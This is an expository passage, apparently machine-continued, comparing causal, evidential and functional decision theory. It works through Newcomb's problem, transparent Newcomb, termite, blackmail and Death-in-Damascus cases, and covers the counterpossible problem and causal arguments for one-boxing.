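Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by intervening on it. Changing the act now can't change what is in the opaque box, so the chance that the box is full is p either way. The expected value is $1,000,000p for taking only the opaque box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

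Functional decision theorists intervene on the decision rule that produces the act. The predictor forecast the act by working out what this rule would do, so changing the rule changes the prediction too. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so functional decision theorists take one box.

If the predictor is right with probability q, the first and third methods favour taking one box whenever q is above 50.05%. This fits Lewis's remark that a predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. With the second method, the predictor's accuracy does not affect the choice.

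Evidential and functional decision theory give the same numbers here, but they can disagree. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a homeowner who hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether there are termites sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only in two cases: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse.

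Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there are no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average. People who would pay lose $10,990, because they have termites just as often and also pay $1,000 in the other 99% of cases. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

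### One graph for all three

MacDermott and colleagues represent the three methods as different operations on one mechanised causal graph, which includes variables for how the act and the prediction come about. In Newcomb's problem, two chains of arrows start from the decision rule:

Decision rule → act → money

Decision rule → how the predictor predicts → prediction → money

Conditioning on the act gives information about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act gives no information about the prediction. Intervening on the rule changes the act, the prediction and everything that depends on them.

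The methods also require different data. To condition on the act, a player needs only records of what similar players did and won. To estimate the effect of intervening on the act, an experimenter has to assign acts to players at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. To estimate the effect of the rule, the experimenter assigns rules instead.

### When the player can see the money

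In a version called transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent, so the player sees whether the second box is full before choosing. If the predictor forecasts the act, the graph contains a loop:

Contents → act → prediction → contents

MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by making the prediction depend on the decision rule. Their predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the player would take one box on seeing it full. The player has four possible rules, and the table shows what a perfect predictor could put in the box:

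| Player's rule | Forecast of the act | Forecast of the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Full | Full |
| Always take both | Empty | Empty |
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | Full or empty | Full |
| Both if it is full, one box if it is empty | Neither is consistent | Empty |

In the last row, the player makes any forecast of the act wrong, as the cautious White did in the chess game. But a forecast of the response to a full box always has exactly one consistent value, because the rule fixes that response even if the player never sees a full box. If the prediction is of this response, the arrows run from the rule to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents, and from the contents and the rule to the act, so there is no loop.

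This makes the problem well defined by changing what the predictor forecasts. A player with the last rule finds the second box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. The predictor correctly forecast what the player would have done with a full box, but not what the player actually did.

A player who sees a full box can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Evidential and causal decision theorists both take the larger sum, because the act no longer provides any information about the contents. If the predictor is 99% accurate, however, such players rarely see a full box. Their average payoff is

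0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A player who takes one box if the second is full, and both if it is empty, averages

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Functional decision theorists follow this second rule. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the player must then change the usual calculation in two ways, by evaluating whole rules instead of acts and by not conditioning on what they have seen. They call theories that do this "updateless". A player who evaluated rules after conditioning on a full box would generally still take both boxes.

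Their classification combines the updateless and ordinary versions with the three methods. The last column of the table is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code:

| Method | Conditions on observations? | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Yes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Yes | Both | Both | Defect |
| Functional | Yes | One box | Both | Cooperate |
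| Evidential | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal | No | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | No | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The usual evidential and causal theories are in the first two rows, and functional decision theory is in the last. The answer in transparent Newcomb depends only on whether the player conditions on observations. The answer in the twin case depends on what it means to change a rule. A physical intervention could change how the source code compiles on one player's machine, which wouldn't affect the twin. A logical intervention would change what the code compiles to everywhere, so it would change both players.

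Ignoring an observation can be expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer whose program will publish material that costs the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay, but wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. People who refuse lose $900 on average, and people who pay always lose $1,000, so functional decision theorists refuse. They refuse even after receiving a blackmail letter, when they know the prediction was wrong and refusing will cost them $1,000,000. Refusing is the best rule to adopt beforehand, but it is much harder to defend as the best choice after the letter arrives.

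### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares base their theory on subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. Likewise, a player's act and an accurate simulation of the player both depend on the output of the player's decision function.

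Two calculators on Earth have a shared history, which might causally explain why their answers match. But people and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, the note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone isn't subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The theory uses this distinction to separate a predictor, who works out what the player will do, from termites, which don't.

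Players who treat a prediction as independent of their act can also struggle to settle on a choice. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already perfectly predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man, and fleeing costs $1,000.

If a causal decision theorist expects to stay, Death is probably in Damascus and fleeing looks better, but if he expects to flee, staying looks better. The two options balance only when he gives himself a 50.05% chance of staying, which is another fixed point. He then chooses as if he had about a 50% chance of survival, though he knows he has none. A functional decision theorist expects Death to be wherever he goes, so he stays and saves the $1,000.

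### What if a computation had a different output?

A deterministic program has only one output for each input, so if a player's program takes one box, asking what would happen if it took both is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Philosophers call a question with an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and functional decision theorists must answer one whenever they compare options.

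*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something it doesn't return, and how this would affect other algorithms. The paper adds that it isn't clear whether these questions are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such cases the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also treats this as a central challenge for the theory.

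*Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes a sharper version of the objection from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, which is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the program in fact takes one box, a player who supposes that it takes both could derive that the opaque box is empty, or equally well that it is full. The spurious proof about the $5 and the $10 relies on the same feature of logic.

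Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This helps a player who hasn't yet worked out what their program will do, but it is less help to a functional decision theorist who must imagine taking both boxes despite knowing the theory well and being almost certain to take only one.

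Asking what would happen if the player used a different decision function does not avoid the problem. Running another program involves no contradiction, but the predictor forecast the output of the actual function. For the prediction to change, the player must imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it had a different output, which raises the original question again.

The paper's formal version takes as given a graph of what depends on the function's output, so it doesn't have to define what follows from a false statement. It then applies Pearl's intervention to that output. Only the variables downstream change, so the player can't derive whatever they like. This answers Schwarz's objection, but somebody has to supply the graph. Experiments can test a causal graph, whereas MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to discover the effects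 of a logical intervention. They suggest conditioning on the decision rule instead, which needs only observations and seems to give different advice only in problems that may not be well defined.

Causal decision theorists also have to compare options that can't occur, because a player in a deterministic world can physically perform only one act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that every decision theory has to ask what would happen if the decision function gave another answer. To make this possible, causal decision theory changes the least about the world and evidential decision theory changes the most. The comparison is only partly fair, because a different act contradicts only the past and the laws of physics, while a different output of the decision function contradicts arithmetic, and researchers have a much better idea of how to model the first.

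### Causal arguments for taking one box

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box without any appeal to logical causation. He distinguishes the decision, a mental state in which beliefs and desires lead to an intention, from the act that follows. If the predictor responds to the decision, it is a common cause:

Prediction ← decision → act

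The decision affects both the act and the prediction, but the act doesn't affect the prediction. Deciding to take one box therefore causes the predictor to fill it. If a modeller removes the decision from the graph, the reduced graph has an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn stresses that this arrow reflects only their common cause, not backwards causation.

Spohn's argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, so you can't intend to. Spohn says you should make up your mind to drink before midnight, which includes refusing to reconsider, and then drink.

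An earlier causal analysis by Ellery Eells reached the opposite conclusion for Newcomb's problem. Eells supposed that something further back, such as the player's character, caused both the prediction and the decision:

Prediction ← earlier cause → decision → act

A player who knows their own decision learns nothing more about the prediction by acting, and changing the decision wouldn't change the prediction, so the player should take both boxes. The two analyses therefore differ on whether the predictor responds to the decision itself or to something before it.

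Spohn's account has a difficulty with timing, since a player may first hear of the problem while standing in front of the boxes. He answers that rational players can discover that they were committed to one box all along, just as most people believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He admits that this may be the weak part. His account also gives a player who really does decide at the last moment no reason to take one box. Because his decision variable contains beliefs and desires, his solution takes belief as basic.

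Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study another causal argument. If the predictor works by simulating the player, the player can't be sure of not being the simulation. A simulated player who takes one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, while a real one loses $1,000. If the player thinks both possibilities are equally likely, taking one box gains

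0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A chance of just over 0.1% that the player is the simulation is enough to favour taking one box. Unlike in Spohn's account, the player affects either the prediction or the real act, but never both. The argument depends on the player's beliefs about who they are. Cooper and colleagues extend it to many kinds of prediction, but find cases that no reasonable theory of such beliefs can handle. In these cases, a tiny change in the player's rule makes the prediction jump.

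### Whether the player's theory affects the prediction

Followers of each theory often say it does better than the others without defining "better". Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticizes several authors for this, including Levinstein and Soares (2020) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He proposes comparing the theories as a policymaker would, by asking which one would give people the highest average payoff if education could make everyone follow it.

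His model has a variable for the player's decision theory, with an arrow to the act and possibly another to the prediction. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction. He assumes that players have accurate models of the population, that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theorists to take one box, and that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same predictions.

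Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast "both boxes" if everyone follows causal decision theory than if everyone follows evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists always gain the $1,000 but lose $1,000,000 × Δ on average. They come out ahead if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

Three examples show how the result depends on Δ:

| Forecasts of "both boxes" if everyone is causal | If everyone is evidential | Δ | Average payoff, causal | Average payoff, evidential |
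|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 50.05% | 49.95% | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The predictor's past accuracy doesn't determine Δ. Suppose older people tend to be evidential decision theorists, younger people tend to be causal ones, and the predictor looks only at age. It could have an excellent record, but teaching a young person evidential decision theory would change the act and not the prediction. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about a predictor that uses only the player's DNA at birth, since no later commitment by the player can cause it to fill the box.

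A causal decision theorist may take both boxes even if Δ is large. They can agree that it would be profitable to have been taught another theory, but argue that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this predictor rewards people for what they will choose, however they arrive at it, so anyone can win by predictably taking one box. They say a predictor would be unfair if it paid people for using a particular method of reasoning, but admit they have no formal definition of a fair problem.

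### What to hold fixed

In factored spaces, the answer also depends on how the prediction is connected to the choice. If the predictor misreads 1% of players at random, the event "the player chooses one box" is counterfactable, so the framework gives a definite answer to what would happen if it occurred. The opaque box would be full 99% of the time, and the evidential and causal approaches both favour taking only that box.

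If the predictor instead reads intentions perfectly but 1% of players act against theirs, and half of all players intend to take one box, acts and predictions match exactly as often as before. But "the player takes one box" no longer shows what the player intended, so it isn't counterfactable relative to the money. The two approaches make the event more specific in different ways:

| Approach | Average payoff from one box | Average payoff from both |
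|---|---|---|
| Evidential: the intention usually matches the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal: the player would act this way whatever they intended | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A framework for dependence can show which quantities vary together and why, even when two cases produce the same statistics. A decision theory must also specify which of these quantities to hold fixed when comparing options.

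In the transparent version, the player must choose whether to hold the contents of the second box fixed, even if only the predictor makes errors. Among the states where the second box is full, players who take both boxes get $1,000 more than players who take one. Averaged over all states, players whose rule is to take only the second box when it is full get $979,010 more than players who always take both. The two comparisons use the same factors, histories and probabilities, and differ only in that choice.
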